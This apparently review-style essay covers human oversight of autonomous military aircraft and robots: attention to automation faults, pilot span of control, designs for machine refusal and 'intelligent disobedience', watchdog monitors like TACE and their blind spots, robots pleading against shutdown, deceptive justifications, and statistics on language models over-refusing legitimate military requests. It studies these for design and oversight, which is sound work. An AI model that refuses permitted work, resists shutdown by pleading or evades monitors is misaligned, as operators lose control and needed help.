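A pilot who could check the automation at the right moments would not have to watch it all the time. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and other tasks. Participants flew in real combat manoeuvres while the researchers simulated autonomous control of the aircraft. They worked on tasks related to the fight with and without the attention system. Their task performance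 and trust were higher with the system, and their workload was lower.

The abstract does not give the size of these changes, and more trust is an improvement only if the autonomy is reliable enough to justify it. For deviations, the most important measure is whether the pilots also caught more of the autonomy's errors, which is different from how well they did their other tasks.

In a 2024 Georgia Tech study, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 people in a simulated surveillance aircraft with an automated pilot. The participants came from the university and the surrounding area, and their average age was 23. They acted as intelligence analysts, identifying armed enemy ships hidden among fishing and cargo vessels. The aircraft was damaged if it flew within range of an enemy ship's weapons.

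One version of the automated pilot flew a fixed search pattern, so the analyst had to redirect it around danger. The other avoided the ships by itself, using a method called control barrier functions. For each ship i, the software uses a quantity hᵢ that is positive when the aircraft is out of range and zero at the edge. At every moment it picks the control command u closest to the planned command û that satisfies:

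dhᵢ/dt ≥ −αᵢ(hᵢ) for every ship i

The function αᵢ is zero at the edge of the ship's range, so the aircraft can approach freely from far away, must slow its approach as it gets closer, and can't cross the edge. This works as long as some command satisfies all the conditions at once. When several ships close in from different sides, there may be no such command.

Both versions suffered negligible damage when there were few ships, but the self-avoiding version suffered much less when there were many, although its missions took longer. Its scores, which combined damage and time on a scale from 0 to 1, were also more consistent. The middle half spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 for the other version.

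But the software sometimes failed to find a safe command, and then it gave no warning and flew on towards the enemy ship. Participants who did not step in suffered damage, and at least five unusually high damage scores came from these failures. The participants spent as much of their time looking at the control display as they did with the simpler pilot, but this was evidently not enough for them to notice that the aircraft had stopped avoiding danger.

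Agbeyibor and colleagues also report that awareness fell. With many ships, 70.3% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after using the simpler pilot, compared with 44.4% after using the self-avoiding one. But participants were asked how many red targets had appeared after using the simpler pilot, and which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships after using the self-avoiding one. The second question may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap, so the missed failures are better evidence of lost awareness than the scores.

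Some participants instead kept overriding the search pattern because they preferred their own. Several also complained that the aircraft did not turn as soon as they told it to. An aircraft needs time and space to turn, but the display drew its route as straight lines. An operator in a hurry could easily mistake such a delay for a refusal.

The participants were young civilians using an unrealistic flight model, so the numbers may not apply to military crews. The Patriot crews, however, were trained soldiers, and their system also gave no sign that it was wrong.

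### How many aircraft can one person judge?

The US Air Force plans to have at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) by 2032 and to make F-22 pilots their first airborne controllers. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warning that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the systems are connected. On 1 December, he said that mental workload was already overwhelming operators and that the decisions they face with CCAs must become simple and intuitive.

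A simple display would help a pilot give orders but may not help with a surprising deviation, because the detail a designer removes to save attention may be what the pilot needs to tell a fault from a good idea. Cropsey was describing a problem the Air Force still has to solve and presented no measurements, so we can't tell from the warning where the limit lies.

The flight trials so far don't either. Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025) reported that an F-22 pilot had commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, in October 2025. A year later, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44, the production version of Anduril's CCA, for the first time, according to Trevithick's *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (2026). Both reports describe one pilot commanding one drone, while proposals for operational use have ranged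 from three to eight CCAs per fighter.

The pilot's task grows as the number of aircraft increases. Search estimates that a pilot in a fast fighter can spare attention for one command every five minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that each aircraft does something unexpected once every 30 minutes on average, independently of the others. The last two columns give the chance that a second aircraft does so while the pilot is still assessing the first.

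| Aircraft | Minutes between commands to each | Overlap if assessment takes 1 minute | Overlap if assessment takes 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | none | none |
| 3 | 15 | 6% | 18% |
| 4 | 20 | 10% | 26% |
| 8 | 40 | 21% | 50% |

With eight aircraft and three-minute assessments, half the time the pilot would face a second surprise before dealing with the first. These figures are probably too low for combat, because surprises tend to come together. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, every aircraft nearby may change course within seconds, while the pilot also has to fly the fighter and decide whether to release weapons.

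Lyons and colleagues' experiment gives some support for assigning four aircraft to a pilot, since the pilots could tell the unreliable one from the others. But no scenario had more than one unreliable aircraft, so the experiment did not test how pilots cope with two faults at once. In the Georgia Tech study, people busy with other tasks missed failures in a single aircraft. A force that wants its pilots to judge deviations, not just give orders, should set the number of aircraft by what a pilot can handle when things go wrong rather than on an average flight. It could safely assign more if an aircraft that behaves unexpectedly can hold somewhere safe until the pilot is free, but an aircraft with a missile chasing it cannot wait.

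## How should a machine decide to refuse, and how do people take it?

Patriot's software and Boeing's MCAS did things that nobody had ordered, whereas a machine that refuses has been given an order and needs a way to decide against it. Some designers have the machine run a series of checks before it accepts an order. Others put a separate monitor in front of the controls to block any command that crosses a fixed limit. Either way, the operator has to decide whether the refusal is right, often without seeing what the machine has detected.

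### Five checks on an order

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it. If an operator orders an uncrewed cargo helicopter to land ammunition in a forest clearing, each unmet condition could give the helicopter a different reason to refuse.

| Check | Why the helicopter might refuse | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
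| Knowledge: does it know how? | It has no procedure for landing on a slope. | Choose a flat site. |
| Capacity: is it physically able? | The load is too heavy for a landing at that altitude. | Lighten the load. |
| Priority and timing: can it do this now? | It is already carrying blood to a field hospital. | Wait, or change the priorities. |
| Role: must it obey this person? | The order came from someone with no authority over it. | Get the order from the right person. |
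| Permission: does the order break a rule? | Its camera shows people standing in the clearing. | Find out whether anyone is there. |

In all five cases the operator sees the same thing, a helicopter that does not land. Insisting is pointless if the helicopter lacks a procedure or the load is too heavy. If the camera shows people, the operator has to judge whether the camera is right, and insisting could kill someone.

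Briggs and Scheutz built a first version of these checks for the Nao, a small humanoid robot. It adopts a goal according to this rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

In words, robot α takes on goal φ if it is obligated to do φ and has no permission to leave φ undone. The obligation depends on who gives the order. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain reserved ones. The robot has permission to decline if the action could harm anyone, including the robot.

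A military machine could not use that safety rule unchanged. Any helicopter landing could harm someone, so the rule would let the helicopter refuse every landing. The helicopter would need to weigh how likely and how serious the harm is against the consequences of not delivering the ammunition. An operator needs the same uncertain estimates for the override threshold.

In the published demonstration, a person told the Nao to walk forward while it stood at the edge of a raised surface. The order passed the early checks, but when the robot began to walk, its sonar found nothing ahead to stand on, so it declined and gave that reason. It also stored that fact, and when the person repeated the order, it declined on safety grounds without trying to move. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked forward at the next order.

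The promise worked because the safety rule allows exceptions, which let a person correct a robot that has incomplete information. But the published rules include no test of whether the promise is true. If the helicopter's operator wrongly replied that the clearing was empty, the same kind of exception would let it land on the people its camera had detected. The demonstration shows that the mechanism can run, but Briggs and Scheutz left user tests for future work.

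### Before and after the refusal

The five checks concern a single moment, but a refusal can build up over time and continue after the machine declines. Aha and Coman (2017) divide this process into four stages in *The AI Rebellion*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory. They use "rebellion" to cover reluctance, protest and refusal, and assume that the machine normally cooperates.

During pre-rebellion, the machine observes changes that might give it a reason to refuse. The helicopter might detect figures moving towards the clearing. In rebellion deliberation, it weighs the reasons for and against refusing. In rebellion execution, it declines the order through a message or its behaviour. In post-rebellion, it reacts to the operator's response, for example by repeating or dropping its objection.

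An operator can get involved before the machine refuses. If the helicopter reports the figures as soon as it detects them, the operator can pick another clearing, and will be less surprised if the helicopter still refuses. In the demonstration, the Nao had almost no pre-rebellion stage, because it discovered the edge only after accepting the order to walk.

Aha and Coman also observe that rebellion usually arises because the two sides have different information. An operator facing a refusal should therefore ask what the machine has detected and what information it may lack. The machine's explanation may not settle the matter, though. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses machines that could justify a rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively".

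Running every check on every order would slow the machine down. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to limit the checks. Designers can list in advance the orders the machine will always refuse. They can set triggers, such as a low battery or an interrupted task, that start the checks. Or the machine can examine a random sample of orders and learn which kinds need checking. A fixed list is the easiest for operators to learn, but it cannot cover situations its designers did not foresee. A learned list could cover more of them, but operators would find it harder to predict.

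Slavkovik and colleagues also argue that people should be able to overrule some refusals but not others, and they expand the check on priority. A machine might decline a task because it expects another machine, which has more responsibility for the task, to do it. This saves effort if the machines agree on who is responsible. But if two helicopters each expect the other to deliver ammunition to a platoon, both may refuse, and the platoon won't get any.

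### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs are trained to refuse dangerous orders. If a handler tells a dog to step into the road when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Researchers call this intelligent disobedience, and Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that machines working with people should be capable of it too.

Mirsky distinguishes objecting to a plan from rejecting a single order. A guide robot may be able to take the next turn safely but recognise that the route later reaches a crossing the handler cannot manage. It can then suggest another route before there is any danger. Similarly, a helicopter could safely fly to the next point on its route and still warn that the valley beyond is too narrow to turn around in.

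Mirsky and Peter Stone's model has five steps. The machine starts with standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe, and works out what the person wants now. It then infers how the person plans to get it and checks that plan against both sets of goals. If it finds a conflict, it mediates by asking a question, proposing an alternative or, if necessary, overriding the order. Inferring the plan is the riskiest step for an operator, because the machine may object to a plan the operator never had.

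Mirsky also ranks disobedience from zero to five by how much autonomy it requires. A dog that refuses to cross is at level two, and a dog that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at level three. At level four a machine breaks its own limits, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to move explosives away from a fire. Mirsky found few examples above level three. An operator can usually still choose another action after a machine declines to move, but may have no time to do so once the machine has taken control.

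Mirsky would start with settings where people and machines fully share their goals, within clear limits and under the ultimate control of human designers. Guide robots fit these conditions much better than combat aircraft. An enemy may look for ways to trigger refusals, and Mirsky warns that people could use a machine's ability to disobey to make it ignore its own safeguards.

Even a machine that blocks only harmful orders can stop a mission from succeeding. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a person who proposes actions and a machine that obeys or blocks each one. The person can recognise an action that reaches the goal immediately, but only the machine can tell which actions are harmful. The person gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if harmed. The machine gains 1 for blocking a harmful action, loses 1 for blocking a harmless one and gets nothing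 for reaching the goal.

These rewards can create what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations from which no harmless action leads to the goal. The person keeps giving orders, and the machine keeps blocking the harmful ones. The machine gets 10 points for blocking ten of them but none for helping the person reach the goal.

Hornig and Mirsky argue that a person and a machine that both follow their best strategies will still reach the goal whenever a safe path exists, because the person can keep proposing steps towards it and the machine loses a point each time it blocks one. They assume that the machine always recognises harm, that the surroundings do not change, and that blocking an action leaves everything as it was. But a helicopter burns fuel while it rejects one clearing after another, so refusals that are each sensible could together end in a crash. After several refusals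 in a row, an operator should consider changing the task, perhaps by ordering the helicopter home, instead of suggesting another clearing.

### A monitor that blocks commands

A simpler design leaves the decision to a monitor outside the main software. On 20 July 2023, Air Force testers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida launched a small uncrewed aircraft, the Osprey MK III, and handed control to its onboard autonomy, which they had deliberately programmed to fly the aircraft out of its assigned airspace. According to DVIDS's official release *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*, a "watchdog" disengaged the autonomy each time the aircraft was about to cross the boundary and sent the aircraft to a safe point. This was the first of five flights, which totaled 2.7 hours over three days.

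The watchdog is part of a Johns Hopkins University system called Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE). Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Tests Fully Autonomous UAS Control System*, a report on an earlier trial, explains that TACE sits between the computer running the autonomy and the autopilot. TACE monitors the commands sent to the autopilot and sends the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the autonomy. It can therefore stop a command before the aircraft acts on it.

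In the Eglin test, the aircraft's AI kept heading for the boundary, as its programmers intended, and separate watchdog software stopped it. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*, a press account of the test, wrongly credited the AI with making the right decision. The test is evidence that the watchdog works, but it provides no evidence about the AI's judgement. The main advantage of separating the two is that software that only compares a position with a line on a map is much easier to test than software that has to understand a mission.

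A monitor also protects only against the hazards its designers specified. It could stop the cargo helicopter from landing outside approved sites but would not detect people standing in an approved one. It might block a brief exit from the airspace that would avoid a collision. If it had the wrong position for the aircraft, it would enforce the boundary in the wrong place. It would also miss faults in the autopilot, such as the weight and balance error behind the YFQ-42A crash, because it checks commands before they reach the autopilot.

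The operator may see only an aircraft that suddenly turns away. If the operator also received a short message that the watchdog had taken over, they would know that a fault was not the likely cause and that sending the aircraft back the same way would probably trigger the watchdog again.

### When a robot objects

Designers who want a machine's refusal to stand need to know whether people will accept it. Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, studied whether a robot could persuade a person to abandon an order. People told a Nao robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, to knock down coloured towers of soda cans. Their *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, which reported the first results from this line of research, showed that verbal protests and displays of distress could change what people did.

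The robot's appearance did not seem to matter. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz then found in *When Robots Object* that a protest in words could work even if the robot did not speak it aloud. If this holds for trained operators, a written message in a cockpit could be enough. But knocking over soda cans has no military value, so people gave up little by heeding the protest. The experiments also show only that protest can persuade people, and a machine can protest just as firmly when it is mistaken.

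A machine's protest also takes up the operator's time. The World Economic Forum (2018) described an experiment in which some people had to decide whether to switch off a Nao robot that begged them not to. They took about three times as long to decide as people whose robot did not object, and 13 of them left it on. People were more likely to leave it on if it had not behaved sociably beforehand, perhaps because the plea then surprised them more. If an operator who normally needs five seconds took fifteen, an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second would travel another two kilometres. A plea also contains no information about the mission, so a military system has no good reason to make one.

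Even mild disagreement from a machine can change people's decisions. In an experiment reported in UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, people judged whether an image had shown an enemy or an ally symbol, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. The robot never changed its assessment, and its added remarks, such as "I hope you are right", contained no new evidence. When it disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, even if it looked nothing like a person. An operator could likewise drop a correct order because a machine objected.

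*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) argues that the wording of a refusal matters and reviews what should guide it. Research on tact suggests that a refusal should suit the seriousness of the order and the relationship between the robot and the person. Polite wording is a drawback when there are only seconds to act, because a softened message takes longer to read and may hide how serious the problem is. A blunt message such as "People in landing zone" gives the operator the essential fact.

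### A benchmark for refusals

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduced the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation that scores robots on safety and on how people are likely to take their refusals. A simulated person gives orders, some of them risky, and the robot sees only a noisy estimate of each risk. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative or refuse in one of four styles, from a plain no to a refusal with a reason and a safer option.

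Kuzmenko and Shvai compared simple rules with a robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties.

| Policy | Risky orders that it obeyed and that caused harm | Refusals per run | Share of refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 70.2% | 0 | none made |
| Refuse above a fixed risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% |
| Trained robot | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% |

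The trained robot was much safer, but it made about four unjustified refusals per run, compared with about one for the fixed rule. In a separate comparison, Kuzmenko and Shvai tested trained robots with unfamiliar simulated people and altered conditions, such as noisier risk estimates. For the standard version, harm from risky orders rose from 1.7% to 9.9%, and refusals rose from 14.2 to 27.9 per run. A machine that refuses more often in a new environment is therefore not necessarily safer there.

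Robots also did worse when they could not ask a question or suggest an alternative. Harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0% under familiar conditions. Their score for refusing the right orders, which penalises both missed and unjustified refusals, fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

The trust scores in the simulation come from formulas, so they are not direct evidence about people. To help set those formulas, Kuzmenko and Shvai ran a study in which 54 people judged vignettes, or short written scenes. The participants' average age was 22, and most lived in Ukraine. Each read ten scenes in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky order, such as to lift a crate above its rated capacity. For each scene, the researchers randomly assigned one of three responses: the robot complied, refused while expressing concern about harm, or refused and offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly to move the crate.

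On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the robot an average trust rating of 6.20 when it offered an alternative, 6.11 when it expressed concern and 2.84 when it complied. Offering an alternative scored only 0.09 points higher than expressing concern, so the study gives little reason to prefer it. The study did not include a plain refusal for comparison.

Every order in the study was also unsafe, so refusing was always correct. Participants never saw a robot refuse a sensible order, which is when an operator most needs to be sceptical. They could read that the crate was too heavy, whereas an operator may have only the machine's report. They also had no mission to complete and nobody waiting for the crate. Their answers show how people judge a refusal they already know is right, which is much easier than deciding under pressure whether to believe one.

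### Following a robot that had just failed

In a staged emergency, people behaved very differently from what their calmer judgements would suggest. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide people to a meeting room. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how the robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, led some of them into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one.

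The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had watched it fail minutes earlier.

The group was small, but all 13 people in it followed a robot that had just failed. If fewer than about 79% of similar people would do that, the chance of all 13 doing so would be below 5%. The participants were mostly students in an unfamiliar situation, though, and the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It was also pointing to a real exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake.

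Smaller follow-up studies are harder to explain away. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Georgia Tech also reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This is a direct reason to doubt that vignettes predict behaviour under pressure, because people's judgements in a calm setting wrongly suggested that they would not trust such a robot in an emergency.

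It also raises a problem with offering alternatives, because a machine that refuses and then proposes something else gives the operator a direction to follow. If the cargo helicopter declines one clearing and suggests another, a hurried operator may accept the new site without checking it. The suggestion could be wrong even if the refusal was right, so the operator needs to judge them separately.

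### How often do language models refuse military requests?

Armed forces are exploring language models, the software behind chatbots, for tasks such as planning missions and analysing intelligence. Developers train many of these models to decline dangerous requests, and a model may wrongly classify a soldier's legitimate question as dangerous. How often this happens depends heavily on the questions asked.

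*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 1.7%. The researchers had screened the questions to avoid violence, which would tend to lower the rate. They also counted any answer other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some recorded refusals may have been formatting errors.

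*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found far higher refusal rates. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that they considered realistic and common but likely to trigger a refusal. The 31 public models tested refused between 25.8% and 98.2% of them. Some models also deflected up to 21.3% of the questions without openly refusing. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that public ones refuse too much.

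Both teams tested DeepSeek R1. It refused 1.3% of the exam questions and 25.8% of the veterans' questions, so most of the gap probably comes from the questions. Neither figure is an estimate of the refusal rate in ordinary military work. If, for illustration, one request in twenty were as sensitive as the veterans' questions, and a model refused half of those and 1% of the rest, it would refuse about 3.5% of all requests. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

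Refusals can matter even when they are rare, because they may cluster in urgent work. Borges, Price and Levinson (2026) studied 2,390 real examples from a US student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused authorised requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral language. Refusal rates were highest in the most critical tasks. Johns and colleagues also found models refusing questions about when troops may fire, where words such as "engage" seemed to trigger the refusals. After a refusal, the person asking has to go on without help or spend time rewording the question.

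Wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals in the exam. The best models averaged 95.4% accuracy across the categories and the weakest 81.1%, so even the best were wrong more often than any model refused. After a refusal, users know to look elsewhere, but they may not notice a confident mistake about the rules of engagement.

Buyers have nevertheless started to specify low refusal rates. The Intercept (2026) reported that Pentagon contract paperwork defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The paperwork does not specify which requests the models should accept. A model could have a low refusal rate because it recognises legitimate requests, or because it also accepts unlawful ones. If a model almost never refuses, the operator cannot treat its compliance as evidence that an order is lawful.

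## How should a system tell its operator what it is doing and why?

Operators can judge a deviation far better when they know what the system has detected and what it will do next. Airliner displays often made mode changes so hard to notice that crews missed them, which suggests that systems should show more. But operators have little time to read mid-mission, and a convincing explanation can make a bad manoeuvre look right. Experiments on how much to show have produced conflicting results.

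### The SAT model

Many of these experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Wright, Chen and colleagues explain in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) that each of the model's three levels supports one part of situation awareness. Level 1 covers what the machine is trying to do, Level 2 covers its reasoning, and Level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

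Suppose a drone leaves its patrol route to avoid a radar. Its messages might look like this:

| Level | Operator's question | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| 1: goal and action | What is it trying to do? | "Leaving patrol route at point 4. Flying east around the ridge to reach point 6." |
| 2: reasoning | Why? | "Radar signal west of the ridge. The planned route passes within its range." |
| 3: projection | What should happen? | "Will rejoin at point 6 at 14:20, four minutes late. Fuel is enough to finish the patrol." |
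| 3: uncertainty | How sure is it? | "70% likely that the signal is a missile radar. Position accurate to 3 km." |

The first message shows the operator that the turn is part of a plan rather than a loss of control. The second gives the operator something to check, such as whether anyone else has picked up the radar, and so helps them estimate how likely the deviation is to be right. The third shows that deferring would lose four minutes if all goes well.

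The messages total about 60 words. An operator reading four words a second needs 15 seconds to read them all, and an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second covers three kilometres in that time. The first message alone takes about four seconds to read.

### Explanations help people accept good advice

In an experiment on managing several uncrewed vehicles, Mercado and colleagues (2016) found early support for showing operators more information. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), greater transparency helped people use the machine's recommendations more accurately and trust the system more, without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Mercado's team also tried adding information about uncertainty in the surroundings. In experiments of this kind, a message might warn that fog could affect a vehicle's speed.

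Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave a similar task to 131 students. On each of 200 missions, the students chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The display always showed how much weight the software gave each factor, and for half the missions it also had bar charts of the software's calculations. If the software had overlooked rain on the route, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so a careful student could find the mistake.

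With the charts, students accepted more of the correct recommendations and were better overall at telling correct from incorrect ones. Both effects were large by the usual standards, with a partial eta squared of 0.34 for acceptance and 0.16 for telling the two apart. Students also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more, though these effects were smaller.

But participants rejected no more of the wrong recommendations, even though the evidence was on the screen. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. People accepted 94% of right recommendations with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency, but were again no better at rejecting wrong ones. If this carried over to a fleet in which 47 of every 100 surprising deviations are right, operators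 with high transparency would accept about three more of the right deviations than operators with medium transparency, and would catch no more of the 53 wrong ones.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this kind of task and reached the same conclusion. Greater transparency made people more accurate because they accepted good advice more often, but it also made them more inclined to agree with the software in general. All six experiments came from one research group, so other tasks could give a different result.

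### Confidence ratings and advance explanations

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw the software's confidence ratings. Its recommendations were right 90% of the time when rated "highly" confident and 60% of the time when rated "somewhat" confident. The ratings made no overall difference to any measure, but students did pay attention to them. When the rating was only "somewhat" confident, students rejected more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, and they took longer to decide.

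The override threshold may partly explain why the ratings added so little. Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice were equally bad, since either meant choosing the wrong vehicle, so the threshold was 0.5. Ratings of 60% and 90% are both above it, so a student with nothing else to go on should have accepted the advice either way. If wrongly accepting advice had been four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold would have been 0.8, and the rating alone could have changed the decision.

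An older experiment fits this explanation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe how McGuirl and Sarter (2006) showed pilots how confident an automated aid was in its advice when ice might be forming on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the confidence ratings were less prone to automation bias, but some rejected all low-confidence advice, including the 25% that was right.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied both confidence ratings and explanations given beforehand. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision, and software recommended which way to turn. The rules they had learned favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship. In an earlier study, people had often rejected sound recommendations to turn left because these broke the rule.

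For their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues built the rule into the software's calculations and told 72 students so before they started. The students followed 61% of the correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in the earlier study, and 68% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 85%. Operators need both improvements, but the comparison is with a previous study rather than a control group, and the software had changed along with the instructions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the ships ended up farther apart.

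In the second experiment, which did have a control group, half of the 56 students saw a confidence percentage with each recommendation. They followed 75% of the recommendations to turn, compared with 72% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. They followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51% in the control group. That difference is also too uncertain to show that displaying confidence did harm, but it is too large to dismiss. The displayed confidence never fell below 65%, so here too it was never enough reason by itself to reject the advice.

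### The convoy experiments

Wright and colleagues found that one more line of information could undo the benefit of an explanation. Their participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles with software called RoboLeader, which suggested route changes and was right 66% of the time. They also watched camera feeds for threats and handled messages from a commander.

One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw both plus when RoboLeader had received the information behind it. In the first experiment, with data from 60 people, the map showed hazards on the current route but nothing about the alternative. Giving the reason reduced complacency, which the researchers judged mainly by how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. Adding the time increased complacency again and made trust less well calibrated.

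Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. A roadblock report that arrived 20 minutes ago may still be accurate, but the time alone does not help the operator judge whether it is. For the patrol drone, "Radar last detected two minutes ago, still transmitting" would be more useful than a bare time.

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the suggested route. The reasons then had little effect, presumably because people could see for themselves which route was better. The time stamp again seemed to encourage complacency, and people decided faster. Wright (2016) reports in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, a dissertation on the same two experiments, that reasons did not increase overall workload in either one. People with the fuller map also rejected more suggestions whatever explanation they received, so an independent view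 of the situation made them more willing to disagree with the software.

### The Army aviator experiment

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each performed four desktop tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a moving target and managing fuel. Software estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks and could take over some of them, performing about as well as a novice.

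Every aviator worked under all four combinations of two display types and two handoff methods. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would take over or hand back a task. It also had controls for adjusting how the software made these decisions. The other display had only the switches for each task. Handoffs were either voluntary, where the software made a suggestion and the aviator decided, or forced.

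Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload (η² = .35) and weakened situation awareness, and that voluntary handoffs improved awareness and trust calibration. They recommend plain displays and voluntary handoffs in demanding phases of flight, and explanations only during training, in quieter periods or when the pilot asks. Their average scores support only part of this. In the scores below, higher is better for the first four measures.

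| Measure | No panel, voluntary | No panel, forced | Panel, voluntary | Panel, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Watching warning lights | 66.6 | 63.8 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.8 | 61.1 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| Looking at the fuel task while automated | 12% | 18% | 14% | 33% |

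The panel lowered comprehension, mostly in forced handoffs. In voluntary handoffs, the drop was only 0.03. The panel was also associated with much better projection, although Vogl and colleagues write that plain displays improved projection.

The finding on workload is harder to accept. The η² of .35 comes from a test that combined ten measures, and it does not show the direction of the effect. Only two of the ten measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light task, differed clearly between displays when tested separately. Vogl and colleagues say both were worse with the panel, but the averages they report are better with the panel, so either the averages or the summary must be wrong. The aviators reported about the same workload with both displays.

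Vogl and colleagues treated less time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of trust. After correction for multiple tests, time spent looking at the fuel task was the only individual trust measure that differed between handoff methods. But trust is calibrated only if it matches reliability, and the software's reliability stayed the same throughout. Voluntary handoffs may have led aviators to monitor the software less, which isn't necessarily an improvement when the software performs like a novice.

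The comprehension results are better evidence for voluntary handoffs, since comprehension improved with both displays. But part of that gain may come from the questions, because one was about which tasks had recently been automated, and people who had pressed the switches themselves would remember that more easily.

### Why the results differ

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe an earlier review in which more transparency also failed to improve performance consistently, possibly because its value depends on the context and the type of information. The main experiments discussed here differ in context, type of information and participants.

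| Experiment | Participants | Extra information | Other tasks at the same time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | 60 people, average age 21 | Reason for a new route | Yes | Less complacency |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 131 students | Calculation behind the advice | No | Better use of right advice, faster decisions |
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | 72 students | Rule behind the advice, explained beforehand | No | Better compliance than in an earlier study |
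| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | 56 students | Confidence percentage | No | No clear change |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 Army aviators | Workload estimate and thresholds | Yes | Lower comprehension, better projection, unclear effect on workload |

The convoy supervisors were also busy and still benefited from being given reasons, so a heavy load of other tasks can't be the whole explanation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also cite experiments in which transparency improved accuracy when people had other tasks or little time, although it did not remove the harm those pressures caused.

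The aviators' experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency improves performance. But no experiment here gave students and aviators the same task, so the data cannot separate the effect of experience from that of the task.

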